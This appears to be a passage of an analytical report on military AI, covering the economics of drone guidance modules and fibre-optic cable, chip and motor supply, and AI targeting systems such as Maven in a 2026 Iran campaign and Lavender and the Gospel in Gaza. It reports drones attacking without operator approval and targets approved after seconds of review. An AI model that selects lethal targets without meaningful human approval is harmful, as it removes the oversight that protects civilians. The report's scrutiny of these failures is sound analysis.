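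A few reports describe drones that needed no pilot. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, said in June 2026 that ten quadcopters had flown to the front near the town of Chasiv Yar, cut their communications and switched to a "Terminator mode", in which they were to attack any target they found in a set area. The test took place around mid-2024, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Nobody watched the attack. Crews sent piloted drones afterwards, found a couple of dead Russian soldiers and inferred that the quadcopters had killed them, according to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026).

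Russia may be making more regular use of drones that pick their own targets. According to Stepanenko, by mid-2025 its forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 drones of one such type a day, in test groups of two to six. Ruberry (2026) reported on 24 August 2026 that a fully autonomous Russian drone had killed three Ukrainians. Developers and soldiers on the Ukrainian side mostly describe more limited autonomy. One who builds drones for the National Guard told Euromaidan Press that both armies had the capability but did not use it widely. Another described the current technology as "task-level autonomy", meaning separate functions such as tracking and assisted navigation.

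Taken at face value, these cases show that a drone can find and kill people without an operator's approval. But a buyer can learn almost nothing about value from them, because ten drones and perhaps two deaths do not establish a success rate, and nobody knows how ten piloted drones would have done over the same ground that day.

### What a module is worth

The reported prices are low. The Fourth Law's module costs $50 to $100, and Makarchuk put a simple AI targeting system at about $150 per drone. The example here uses $300 to allow for a better camera and installation.

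Take a $500 airframe and the middle of Bondar's ranges. At a success rate of 15 percent, each success costs $500 ÷ 0.15, or $3,333. With the module the drone costs $800 and succeeds 75 percent of the time, so each success costs $1,067. By the formula in the first section, the module would break even at

$500 × (0.75 ÷ 0.15 − 1) = $2,000

For a skilled pilot who already succeeds 40 percent of the time, each success costs $1,250 without the module. The module still lowers that cost, but only if its price is below about $438. The same calculation can use the 50 percent success rate that the Nemesis brigade reported instead of Bondar's 75 percent.

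| Success rate without and with guidance | Cost per success, no module | With a $300 module | With a $100 module | Break-even price of module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% → 75% | $3,333 | $1,067 | $800 | $2,000 |
| 40% → 75% | $1,250 | $1,067 | $800 | $438 |
| 15% → 50% | $3,333 | $1,600 | $1,200 | $1,167 |
| 40% → 50% | $1,250 | $1,600 | $1,200 | $125 |

The $300 module loses money only in the last row, but the loss there is substantial. The $100 module pays for itself in every row. It needs to raise the success rate by only a fifth, for example from 15 percent to 18, so it would be worth buying even if the real gain were much smaller than CSIS's interviewees claimed. The 2024 kits did not achieve even that increase, because crews who had not learned to use them saw no gain.

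Soldiers seem to reason similarly. According to Euromaidan Press, pilots often prefer to buy another drone rather than an expensive attachment.

A guidance module is easier to justify on a more expensive airframe. Wong Yee Fay put the drones in Ukraine's campaign against Russian supply lines at a few thousand dollars each. On a $3,000 airframe, a $300 module has to improve the success rate by a tenth to pay for itself. This would help explain why guidance has spread so fast on fixed-wing drones while many crews flying short-range drones turned to cables.

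If the first row is right, the army pays $100 or less for a module worth up to $2,000 to it. At least 200 Ukrainian companies are working on military AI, and so many potential rivals keep the price low that the army, not the seller, gets nearly all of the gain.

Further improvements in the success rate are worth less and less. To engage 1,000 targets, an army needs about 6,667 drones at a success rate of 15 percent, 1,333 at 75 percent and 1,111 at 90 percent. Raising the rate from 15 to 75 percent therefore saves more than 5,300 drones, while raising it again to 90 percent saves 222. On a drone that now costs $800 with its first module, the second upgrade is worth at most $160. After that, better results have to come mostly from more drones and crews, until the enemy finds a countermeasure and the success rate drops again.

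### What a fair test would need

Measuring how much guidance adds would require assigning working modules to drones at random. A workshop could fit modules to every drone in a batch and switch off a random half, so that the same crews flew both kinds against similar targets in the same weather. This would stop crews from saving guidance for the easy missions.

The test would have to count every launch, including drones that crashed on take-off or lost contact on the way. A separate count of drones that reached lock-on range would show whether the module improved r or only q. Someone other than the maker would judge from video whether the target was hit, disabled or destroyed, and note whether it was moving and how heavy the jamming was. The test would also have to run for several months, since a module that works in March may face new jammers or new camouflage by June.

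If Bondar is right and guidance raises the success rate from 15 percent to 75, a trial with about 15 guided and 15 unguided flights would usually be enough to detect it. Detecting a rise from 40 percent to 50, the kind of difference that decides whether skilled pilots should have a $300 module, would take nearly 400 flights in each group. Ukraine built more than 1.5 million FPV drones in 2024, or about 4,000 a day, so either trial would use a tiny part of its supply. It would be harder to persuade a unit at war to turn off guidance on randomly chosen flights when its pilots believe it works.

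A third group should fly fibre-optic drones. Crews at the front often choose between an AI guidance module and a fibre-optic cable, and drones with the module could easily outperform ordinary radio-controlled drones but still do worse than fibre-optic ones.

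## Whether the physical parts are interchangeable: cable, chips and supply

Mulchandani and Shanahan's case for software assumes that hardware has become a cheap commodity. The response to jamming is a natural test of that assumption, because engineers have used both AI guidance and spools of fibre-optic cable, which needed no new algorithm. The Russian and Ukrainian armies now use both methods.

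### Two answers to jamming

On a fibre-optic drone, the pilot's commands and the video travel as light through a thin glass thread that unwinds from a canister on the drone. The drone therefore needs no radio modules, antennas or video transmitter. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), the head of the Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Industries calls it "in a sense, simpler" to produce than a radio drone. Jammers have no radio signal to block, and the drone is hard to detect because its electronics emit very little. According to the U.S. Army's *Fiber Optic Drones*, current countermeasures depend on reaching the cable and have had little success.

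Unlike terminal guidance, a cable gives the pilot a clear picture from launch to impact, even behind a hill or across a belt of jamming. In the previous section's terms, a cable therefore also raises r, the share of drones that get as far as lock-on, whereas guidance mainly raises q, the share of those that then reach the target. Russian crews use a fibre-optic model called the Knyaz Vandal for ambushes, in which the drone sits and waits for a target. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's fiber-optic FPV drones on rise* reports that other crews attack jammers with fibre-optic drones so that ordinary radio drones can follow, which means one cable can raise the value of many drones without one.

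A spool of fibre-optic cable weighs more than a kilogram and shifts the drone's centre of gravity, so manufacturers have to rebalance the whole design. The Institute for the Study of War cites a Ukrainian specialist's warning that adding a cable to one Russian drone would reduce its range and the size of its warhead. The Moscow Times' *A revolution in drone warfare* (2026) points out that the large canister also makes the drone easy to spot. Most units fly fibre-optic drones 15 to 25 kilometres. Some cables reach 50 kilometres, and beyond that a crew needs another way to control the drone.

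A guidance module reduces a drone's range and payload much less than a cable does. Bondar's April 2026 CSIS paper, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, makes this argument for the Molniya, a Russian attack drone that initially cost about $300. Every mass-produced version now has basic terminal guidance. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 in September 2025, compared with 400 of the far more expensive Lancet. Bondar judges the Molniya's resistance to jamming comparable to that of a cable-controlled drone. That seems generous, since terminal guidance helps only after the drone has locked on to its target.

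Fibre-optic drones have also spread unevenly. In January 2026 a Ukrainian officer put them at no more than 15 percent of all drones along the front. Vivdych reported that by September they made up 70 percent of the drones used by the National Guard, but that is only one branch of the forces. Deliveries are a steadier measure. Ukraine's army received 352,000 in roughly the second half of 2025, or about 60,000 a month. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front* implies at least 86,000 a month in early 2026. One Ukrainian pilot had the impression that Russian forces had almost completely switched to fibre, but a brigade in the Kharkiv area described Russian units that still flew mostly radio drones because they lacked trained operators.

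The cable is a very good remedy for jamming over a distance of 20 kilometres, but it does not ease that shortage of operators, because somebody still has to fly each drone all the way to its target. If autonomy software eventually lets one person supervise ten drones, cable will be a poor substitute for it.

American buyers have reached a similar view. In the first phase of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance competition, with more than $1 billion in contracts at stake, a fibre-optic drone from the Ukrainian firm SkyFall and its British partner Skycutter scored 99.3 out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up, according to Steckler. The judges also scored ease of use and speed of production, so the result does not show whether cable or AI is better.

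The University of Georgia's *Fiber-optic drones show profound limits of 'cutting-edge' weapons* argues that the return to wire casts doubt on AI-powered weapons, because they too rely on secure communications. This is a fair objection to plans to steer thousands of machines through one network, but it applies less to terminal guidance, which works without a link.

### The rising price of fibre

For a time the cable was also cheap. A kilometre of standard fibre cost 16 yuan ($2.33) in China in January 2025 and 40 yuan a year later, according to Kyiv Post's *Price of Chinese Fiber-Optic Cable Doubles as Russia Doubles Down on Drones*. In November 2026 the Russian state outlet Vesti, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that the price had jumped from about $4 to $30 a kilometre since the spring. In 404 Media's *War and Data Centers Are Driving Up the Cost of Fiber-Optic Cable*, a Ukrainian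 soldier says that a 50-kilometre spool had gone from $300 to $2,500 by May. The figures don't match exactly, probably because some are for bare fibre and others for finished spools, but they all show prices rising.

Drones caused part of the increase. Russia's share of the world's fibre rose from no more than 1 percent to about 10.5 percent in 2025, or nearly 60 million kilometres, according to Militarnyi's *Starlink Becomes Cheaper Than Coil of Fiber Optic Cable for Controlling Drones*. The other cause is AI data centres, which connect their processors with optical links. Large clusters need enormous lengths of fibre, so their builders now bid against drone makers, as Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers trigger fiber optic cable shortage, squeezing Ukrainian drone operations* reports.

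The effect on the choice between cable and guidance is easy to work out. Take a $500 airframe and 20 kilometres of fibre.

| | Cost of addition | Cost of drone | Success rate needed to match a guided drone that succeeds half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI guidance module | $100 | $600 | 50% |
| Cable at $4 per km | $80 | $580 | 48% |
| Cable at $30 per km | $600 | $1,100 | 92% |

At the old price, cable was the better buy if it worked about as well as guidance, but at the new price it has to work on 92 percent of flights. The last column compares only the cost of the drones. If crew time costs $750 a flight, the illustrative figure used earlier, the required rate falls to about 69 percent, because crew time makes each failed flight more expensive. Cable drones may well reach that rate. Soldiers prize them for near-certain control, but no public trial has measured how often they succeed.

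The National Guard was flying mostly cable drones in September, well into the price rise, which suggests that its crews think guidance works noticeably less well than a cable. The choice may also reflect who pays, since a crew that receives drones through state contracts has little reason to care what the fibre costs. The soldier quoted by 404 Media, who buys spools, wrote that fibre-optic drones had become less common.

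So the value of a guidance module depends partly on the price of optical fibre. When fibre was $4 a kilometre, few commanders had reason to pay much for software that did a similar job over short distances. At $30 a kilometre, the same software is worth several hundred dollars more to them.

Ukraine makes no optical fibre, and Russia's only plant has been destroyed, according to 404 Media. Both therefore depend on China, which produces roughly 60 percent of the world's supply. Russia buys in bulk, while Ukraine's orders are split among hundreds of firms and middlemen. 15min's *Rusija masiškai superka kinišką šviesolaidį dronams ir stumia iš rinkos Ukrainą*, a Lithuanian report, describes Russia as pushing Ukraine out of the market.

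Russia also orders its spools ready-wound from China, whereas Ukraine had to learn winding almost from scratch. The fibre lacks the sheath that protects an internet cable, and one kink ruins a spool. Most Ukrainian winding machines are homemade, and a momentary power cut can spoil a batch. In February 2026 Ukraine presented a spool of its own design, the Silkworm, and one specialist told The Moscow Times that the country was using fewer and fewer Chinese spools. With spools wound at home, Ukraine no longer needs Chinese winding, but it still depends on imported glass.

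Ukraine's defence ministry has reduced the effect of rising fibre prices on manufacturers with contracts that tie the price of a drone to the price of fibre. Before that, some manufacturers were filling fixed-price orders at a loss. The new contracts keep factories working by moving that cost to the state.

### What a small drone can compute

AI guidance has a physical constraint of its own, which engineers call size, weight and power. A drone's computer takes up weight that could have gone to explosives or battery. It draws current, gives off heat, and has to fit between the arms of a quadcopter. A chatbot avoids all this by running in a distant data centre, but a drone under jamming can't send its pictures anywhere. (A fibre-optic drone could, in principle, since the large computer could stay with the pilot.)

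Speed matters as much as accuracy. A camera that takes 30 frames a second leaves about 33 milliseconds to process each one. If a larger, more accurate model needed half a second, a drone flying at 20 metres a second would travel 10 metres between results, more than the length of a tank. Developers therefore shrink the model until it keeps up, which makes it less accurate. Steckler reports that the best object-detection models for such small devices perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. The figure presumably refers to scores on standard image tests, so it doesn't mean that a drone will miss 30 percent more tanks. Models that can reason about a scene are much further from practical use, because they run far too slowly on a drone's hardware for use in battle.

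Cost may be the tightest limit on an expendable drone's computer. A $1,000 computer would add $10 to the cost of each mission for a reconnaissance drone that flies 100 missions, but $1,000 for an FPV drone, which is destroyed along with its computer when it strikes. This helps explain why the Vector, a reusable German reconnaissance drone, carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small but powerful AI computer, while most FPV drones use something much simpler.

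Better chips are relaxing the limit, at least for mid-sized drones. Investigators have found Jetson Orins in a Shahed-136 and in the V2U, Russia's reportedly self-targeting loitering munition. In the V2U, a chip has also taken the place of the modem. Versions that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems for the mobile phone network, but those from October and November had no communication equipment.

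The 30 percent gap may not close, because laboratory models improve too. But a drone only needs a model good enough for its task. Following a truck that a pilot has already marked takes little computing, and cheap modules can already do it. Telling a working tank from a burnt-out one, or a soldier from a civilian, takes much more computing.

A faster chip alone would not solve those harder problems. Most of Ukraine's huge stock of drone footage comes from cheap analogue cameras, and Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that models trained on it can distinguish a tank from a person but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one. The same seems true of driverless cars. Waymo's cars have room for bulky sensors and large batteries, and the company has recorded over 500,000 hours of driving in the places where they operate, yet they still need help from remote staff in difficult situations. An FPV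 drone has a worse camera and less data, and the enemy is trying to deceive it.

### American chips and Chinese motors

If onboard computing sets the limit, it matters who supplies the chips. The best evidence on this is Ukrainian military intelligence's public database of foreign parts from captured and crashed Russian weapons, which had more than 5,350 entries by January 2026. In its study of Russia, CSIS identified 705 drone parts in the database that could support AI: 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors. Companies headquartered in the United States made about 69 percent of the memory units, 57 percent of the processors and 38 percent of the sensors. Chinese companies made less than 9 percent of the total.

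This seems to contradict what other analysts say about drones and China. Steckler puts China's share of the global drone market at over 80 percent. The Republic of Agora (2025), which republishes think-tank research, carries a similar estimate for small military drones and their components. Nadia Schadlow writes in *Commercial Innovation, Not Government Production, Will Win the Drone War* that China has already restricted exports of batteries, motors and flight controllers to the United States, Europe and Ukraine.

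The two findings are compatible because they concern different parts. CSIS left out motors, batteries and frames, where China is strongest. The V2U fits both findings, with an American Jetson on a Chinese circuit board and Chinese motors and batteries.

A company's headquarters is also a poor guide to the route its chips take. Direct exports to Russia from Western countries fell sharply after 2022, while shipments from China and Hong Kong rose, and CSIS calls China the main conduit for the chips Russia needs. A processor listed as American in the database may therefore have reached Russia only because a Chinese trader sold it. The 9 percent figure probably understates how much Beijing could do to interrupt that trade.

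The study's percentages also need care because CSIS counted every processor that could in theory run AI, and counted an expensive AI computer the same as a cheap control chip. Companies based in Switzerland made over a fifth of the processors, and many of these are probably ordinary controllers that also go into cars and washing machines. The figures are good evidence that Russian drones depend on Western electronics, but weaker evidence about the few chips that make advanced autonomy possible.

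The number of parts needed may matter more than where they come from. Stepanenko's figure of 30 to 50 launches a day for one type of autonomous Russian drone implies at most about 1,500 AI computers a month, few enough to fit in a van, so smugglers can supply them. The 1.5 million FPV drones that Ukraine built in 2024 needed 6 million motors and at least 1.5 million batteries, a trade too large to hide. Export controls on chips are therefore easy to evade when a country needs few of them, while an enforced Chinese embargo on motors would hurt within months.

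China has not imposed one. Bondar's 2025 study for CSIS lists Chinese restrictions among the pressures that shape Ukraine's industry, but Ukrainian factories still use cheap Chinese parts. Ukraine's defence ministry said that 96.2 percent of the drones its forces used in 2024 were produced at home. That figure is based on where the drones were assembled, not where their motors came from.

The United States has the opposite problem. It is home to Nvidia, but it restricts Chinese components in its weapons, and one manufacturer told Steckler that building drones there is "literally 100 times more expensive". That is one company's estimate and sounds exaggerated, though labour alone costs about ten times as much, since a Ukrainian drone worker earns about $500 a month and a comparable American over $5,000. Despite these restrictions, many drones on the Pentagon's own approved list still contain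 Chinese motors, batteries or controllers. American firms would struggle to source simple chips as well as motors, because China is on course to dominate the older types that drones use for flight control and radio.

### How quickly each side copies the other

Advocates of software also consider hardware the lesser asset because it is easier to copy. Bondar's 2025 study holds that an enemy can replicate a drone's hardware in weeks, while encryption makes the onboard AI software much harder to copy. If so, a lead in software would last longer than a lead in airframes.

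The record on hardware only partly supports this. Ukrainian troops first saw Russian fibre-optic drones in combat in autumn 2024. By mid-2025 Ukraine had begun to replicate them in earnest, and within months it had approved more than 80 designs, according to the Atlantic Council. Yet in January 2026 Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said his forces were still catching up. Ukrainian engineers understood how the fibre spools worked, but they lacked the winding machines, the supply of fibre and the experience to make reliable spools by the hundred thousand.

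Russia's copies of the Shahed followed a similar course. Iran first sent parts for assembly at Alabuga in Russia, and the early drones were almost identical to the originals. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes how a second factory, at Izhevsk, began production in 2023 and redesigned the drone to use fewer foreign parts, for instance by replacing a honeycomb lining with foam. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia is committed to advancing drone technology* says this version, known as the Garpiya, was very probably reverse-engineered to cut costs. Copying a drawing or building a prototype may take only weeks, but mass production took much longer in both cases, even with Iran's help in one of them.

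Bondar is right that encryption protects what is on a captured drone. The VGI-9 guidance system also requires a PIN before each mission, so a soldier who picks one up can't simply use it. But an enemy rarely needs the software from that particular drone, because both sides start from code that anyone can download. In the same study, Bondar praises Ukrainian firms for building on open-source programs, which is fast and cheap. Much of their visual AI relies on YOLOv8, a free object-detection model, and the V2U reportedly runs a trained version of YOLOv5, an earlier release in the same series.

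Encryption can protect the work added afterwards, namely the network as trained on battlefield images and the adjustments that let it run on a cheap chip. These take effort to reproduce, and they may explain why one firm's drone keeps tracking a truck in shadow while another's loses it. Still, Russia has its own footage and engineers. It had basic guidance on all its mass-produced Molniyas about two years after Ukraine first used the technology on a large scale, and there is no sign that it needed to decrypt anything.

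Recognition models also go out of date too quickly for secrecy to protect a lead for long. Advantages that a rival cannot get from a captured drone or a download last longer. These are fresh combat data and people who know how to use it for software, and factories and access to materials for hardware.

### Which parts are scarce, and for whom

"Commodity" can mean that many suppliers sell much the same product, or that a buyer can always get the product. Most drone parts are commodities in the first sense. A crew can replace one maker's motor with another's, and hundreds of firms can assemble a frame. But if nearly all the alternative suppliers are in China, having many of them offers little protection against Chinese export restrictions.

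| | Ukraine | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames and assembly | Plentiful | Plentiful | Available, but expensive |
| Motors and batteries | Mostly obtainable from China, despite restrictions | Obtainable from China | Scarce if Chinese parts are excluded |
| Optical fibre | Scarce, no domestic production | Imported in bulk at a high price | Domestic production, with competition from data centres |
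| AI computers | Obtainable, too expensive for most FPV drones | Obtainable in small numbers through intermediaries | Plentiful |
| Basic detection software | Free | Free | Free |
| Recent combat data | Plentiful, but mostly from poor cameras | Plentiful | Scarce, apart from what partners share |

The table describes late 2026, and some entries could change quickly. A new fibre plant in Europe would ease Ukraine's supply problem, while a Chinese ban that customs officers actually enforced would make motors the scarcest part in the country. The software case's first premise, that the physical parts are interchangeable, holds for frames in Ukraine but not for optical fibre. In the United States it also fails for motors and batteries, unless the Pentagon accepts Chinese ones.

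The parts can also replace one another, within limits. A commander short of fibre can buy guidance modules, and one short of AI computers can buy cable. Militarnyi reports that even a Starlink terminal, a third way to control a drone, now costs less than a coil of fibre. An army with these options is harder to stop by cutting off any one supply, but its drones need motors and a battery whichever option it uses.

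## AI-driven targeting in Iran, Gaza and Ukraine

Targeting-support systems come closer than drone guidance modules to showing what software adds by itself. A guidance module needs a chip, a camera and a drone to carry them, while a targeting-support system runs on computers at headquarters and directs aircraft and missiles that the force already owns. The United States gave such a system its largest trial so far in Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign against Iran that it began alongside Israel on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Iran was still attacking American forces in the region nearly nine months after the first strikes, and few oil tanker crews dared to use the Strait of Hormuz.

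### From sensor data to an approved target

Wikipedia's *Project Maven* divides targeting into six steps: identify an object, locate it, filter out anything that is not a lawful target, rank the remaining targets, assign each to a firing unit, and fire. The Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, can perform four of these steps.

In the past, one analyst might have had a missile launcher on drone video, another a radio intercept from the same spot, and a third a satellite picture, all on separate systems. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Project Maven in its early years, as recalling that staff spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it.

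Maven puts all the feeds on one map. The version at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, draws a yellow box around the possible launcher, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. The program then lists the aircraft and missiles that could reach the launcher and compares them by time, distance and fuel. An officer chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

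Anthropic's language model Claude was added to the system in late 2024. Staff can ask it questions in ordinary language, and it can look for patterns across thousands of detections or suggest a course of action. According to Klare (2026) in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the combined system can review the damage reports after a strike and produce a new target list within minutes.

AI therefore saves time mostly in collecting and matching information. It does not shorten a bomber's flight to Iran, and a person is still supposed to approve each strike. According to RTÉ, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said that humans would always make the final decision, while AI could cut some processes from hours or days to seconds.

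Cukor's percentages suggest a limit to the gain. If software did all the collecting instantly and analysts thought no faster than before, each analyst could handle at most

1 ÷ 0.03 ≈ 33 times

as many targets. A tenfold gain is therefore possible without taking any time away from human judgement. A fiftyfold gain is not, unless the force adds analysts or lets the machine do some of the analysis too.

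### Where the figure of 5,000 targets a day comes from

The best-known claim about Maven implies that AI increased the number of targets per day more than fiftyfold. Steckler reports that computer vision raised the number from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. Both figures come from an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) who spoke to the journalist Katrina Manson for a book on Project Maven. The NGA, which analyses satellite and aerial images for the American government, produced computer-vision models for Maven, so the official was describing the agency's own work. Neither Steckler nor CSIS describes a test behind the numbers.

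The numbers also describe capacity. Manson's official spoke of how many targets the United States could hit in a day, but "processed" is a safer word. It means that staff can bring that many possible targets to the point where a commander could approve a strike, not that 5,000 weapons are ready to launch. Manson's book was already on sale in early April, so the official was almost certainly not describing results from Iran.

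A senior targeting officer quoted by Wikipedia estimated a far smaller gain. He thought he could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, or 2.7 times as many. Even 30 an hour would come to 720 a day, which seems to contradict the NGA official's figure of fewer than 100 before Maven. The officer was probably counting only his own decisions on targets that other people had prepared, while the official was counting targets that had gone through the whole process. Both estimates could be right if Maven speeds up preparation much more than decisions.

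In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the American targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps used about 20 people, while the 2003 cell had more than 2,000 staff to draw on. An exercise is easier than a war, and the two groups may not have done quite the same work. But even a tenfold reduction in staff, instead of a hundredfold one, would be very valuable to a force that is short of analysts.

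Heavy bombing is also possible without AI. During the invasion of Iraq, the American-led coalition used about 29,000 bombs and missiles in roughly a month. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that striking a thousand targets on the first day in Iran "doesn't have to be because of AI".

### The pace of the strikes on Iran

CENTCOM published running totals during the campaign, including in *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026), *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) and the *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) of 6 April. These totals and the reported figure for the first day give a rough daily rate.

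| Period | Total targets struck by the end | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | More than 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Days 2–13 | About 6,000 | About 420 |
| Days 14–29 | More than 11,000 | About 310 |
| Days 30–38 | More than 13,000 | About 220 |

At 5,000 targets a day, Maven's users could have processed all the campaign's targets in under three days. Even at 1,000 a day, they would have stayed well ahead of the pilots after the first day. If the NGA official's figures are anywhere near right, the speed of targeting did not limit the number of strikes for most of the campaign. The jump from 1,000 to 5,000 therefore cannot have added many strikes, although it may have freed staff for other work or given them more time to check targets.

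The first day is also weaker evidence for Maven than it looks, because air bases, factories and headquarters do not move, and planners could have prepared files on them long before the war. Speed matters far more for "dynamic" targets, which forces find and attack in real time. A mobile launcher, for example, may drive away within minutes. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, counted 4,000 dynamic targets among the 13,000, according to Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026). Maven probably helped most with these strikes, but there is no public estimate of how many of the 4,000 targets would have escaped without it. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on the system's performance.

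Counts of targets leave out some benefits of AI, such as faster warnings to aircrews. Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan of the US Air Force reports in the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* that the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with cutting the time needed to warn aircrews of Iranian threats from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A pilot who hears in time that a missile battery has switched on its radar can turn away, saving the aircraft and crew.

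### What ran short instead

Faster targeting is useful only while there are weapons to fire. The United States used $24 billion of major munitions in seven weeks, and restocking could take up to four years, according to a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, described in *The Iran war drained U.S. missile stocks needed to deter China* (John, 2026).

Tomahawk long-range cruise missiles, for example, take years to replace. American forces fired more than 1,000 at Iran, but recent production has been below 200 a year. The Navy has asked for 785 in its 2027 budget, and the first will not arrive until March 2030, according to CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*. Staff who can process 1,000 targets a day could assign all 785 missiles in less than a day.

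Missile stocks did not stop the strikes on Iran, however. CSIS's *Last Rounds?* found that the United States had enough missiles for any plausible course of this war, and that the danger was in future wars. Besides the Tomahawks, American forces used more than 1,100 JASSMs, which are cruise missiles launched from aircraft. Even if each of these roughly 2,100 missiles had hit a separate target, they would have hit only about a sixth of the 13,000 targets. Shorter-range weapons presumably hit most of the others, once American aircraft had damaged Iran's air defences enough to fly closer.

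China's defences would make that much harder. CSIS warns that the shorter-range alternatives put the aircraft and ships that launch them at greater risk. In the opening weeks of a war over Taiwan, long-range missiles could therefore be the limiting factor, and faster targeting would use them up sooner. Better software could still help by picking the 1,000 most important targets out of 10,000, which depends more on judgement than on speed.

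Interceptors, the missiles that shoot down other missiles, ran low for a different reason, which is that enemy launches use them up. Fortune (2026) reported that in seven weeks the United States used about half its stock for THAAD and nearly half for Patriot, its two main ground-based systems against ballistic missiles. Faster targeting can save interceptors by destroying launchers before they fire. Heinrichs's *How the First 100 Hours of Operation Epic Fury Shaped the Ceasefire* cites CENTCOM figures showing that Iranian missile and drone launches had fallen by more than 90 percent by 25 March. The rate fell sharply in the first 100 hours, when American strikes were most intense.

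This is some of the best evidence that rapid strikes had a military effect beyond the number of targets hit. But Iran may also have been holding missiles back for later, and nobody can say how much of the fall is due to Maven and how much to the bombers. The number of interceptors saved was also too small to prevent a shortage. When the United States resumed strikes in July to protect shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, Caine privately warned that a lack of interceptors could make it harder to defend American troops and their allies, according to Ynet's *CENTCOM chief urged halt to Hormuz strikes as targets ran out* (2026), which also relays Cooper's advice to end the July strikes.

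Cooper also had reason to stop because his forces had already hit most of Epic Fury's targets. One option was to return to major combat and attack the remaining 20 percent. If the 13,000 targets already struck were the other 80 percent, the full list had about 16,000, which Maven could process in a little over three days at its claimed top speed. After that, extra processing capacity helps only if it finds new targets worth attacking.

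A military can also lose software it already uses because of a dispute over contract terms. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop terms that restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, which obliged military contractors to remove Claude from their work for the Pentagon. Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, admitted that his department had been "single-threaded" on one supplier and could not easily switch to another model on its classified networks.

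### Lavender, Gospel and the time left for review

Israel used AI to produce targets on a large scale in Gaza well before the war in Iran. The journalist Yuval Abraham published the first detailed accounts in the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. In November 2023 he described the Gospel, which recommends buildings to attack, and in April 2024 he described Lavender, which marks people as suspected militants.

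The Gospel seems to have greatly increased the number of targets the Israeli army can find. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the army, said that it used to find 50 targets in Gaza in a year, while the Gospel produced 100 in a day during the war of May 2021, half of which the army attacked. Israel said it struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023. It struck no more than about 6,000 in 51 days in 2014.

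Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham how Lavender worked. It gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and early in the war it marked up to 37,000 people. The army approved it for wide use after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90 percent of them correct. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

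The army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. In both accounts, software combined intelligence about individuals and a human was supposed to check the result, but the accounts differ on whether that check was real. Inspecting the code could not settle this, because the same program could be a research aid if analysts spent a day on each name, or something close to a kill list if they spent 20 seconds.

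Even if the army's sample was representative, an error rate of 10 percent among 37,000 people means 3,700 were wrongly marked. The size of the list also depended on the score people chose as the threshold for counting someone as a militant. Lowering that threshold produces more targets from the same software and data, and more of them will be wrong. A rise in the number of targets is therefore poor evidence that a program has improved.

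In December 2024 *The New York Times* reported that Israel had also loosened its rules for approving strikes from the first day of the war, letting mid-ranking officers approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. Looser rules would have increased both strikes and civilian deaths even without AI, so it is hard to estimate how much the software contributed to either.

The American figures raise the same concern about time. An officer who decides on 80 targets an hour has 45 seconds for each, compared with two minutes at 30 an hour. Forty-five seconds is very little time to assess a building whose file is out of date, though it may be plenty for a radar site that several sensors have confirmed.

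On the first day of the Iran war, an American missile hit a girls' school in the town of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Klare puts it above 170. The school had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence maps did not show the change. Klare writes that, according to CENTCOM's preliminary assessment, the building ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. American officials told *The New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and blamed "human error in wartime". The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

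The two explanations are compatible. People failed to update the map, and a faster process left less opportunity for someone to notice. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that if AI only copies existing tasks, it can speed up errors that come from unchallenged assumptions. If the error rate stays constant, the number of mistakes rises in proportion to the number of targets.

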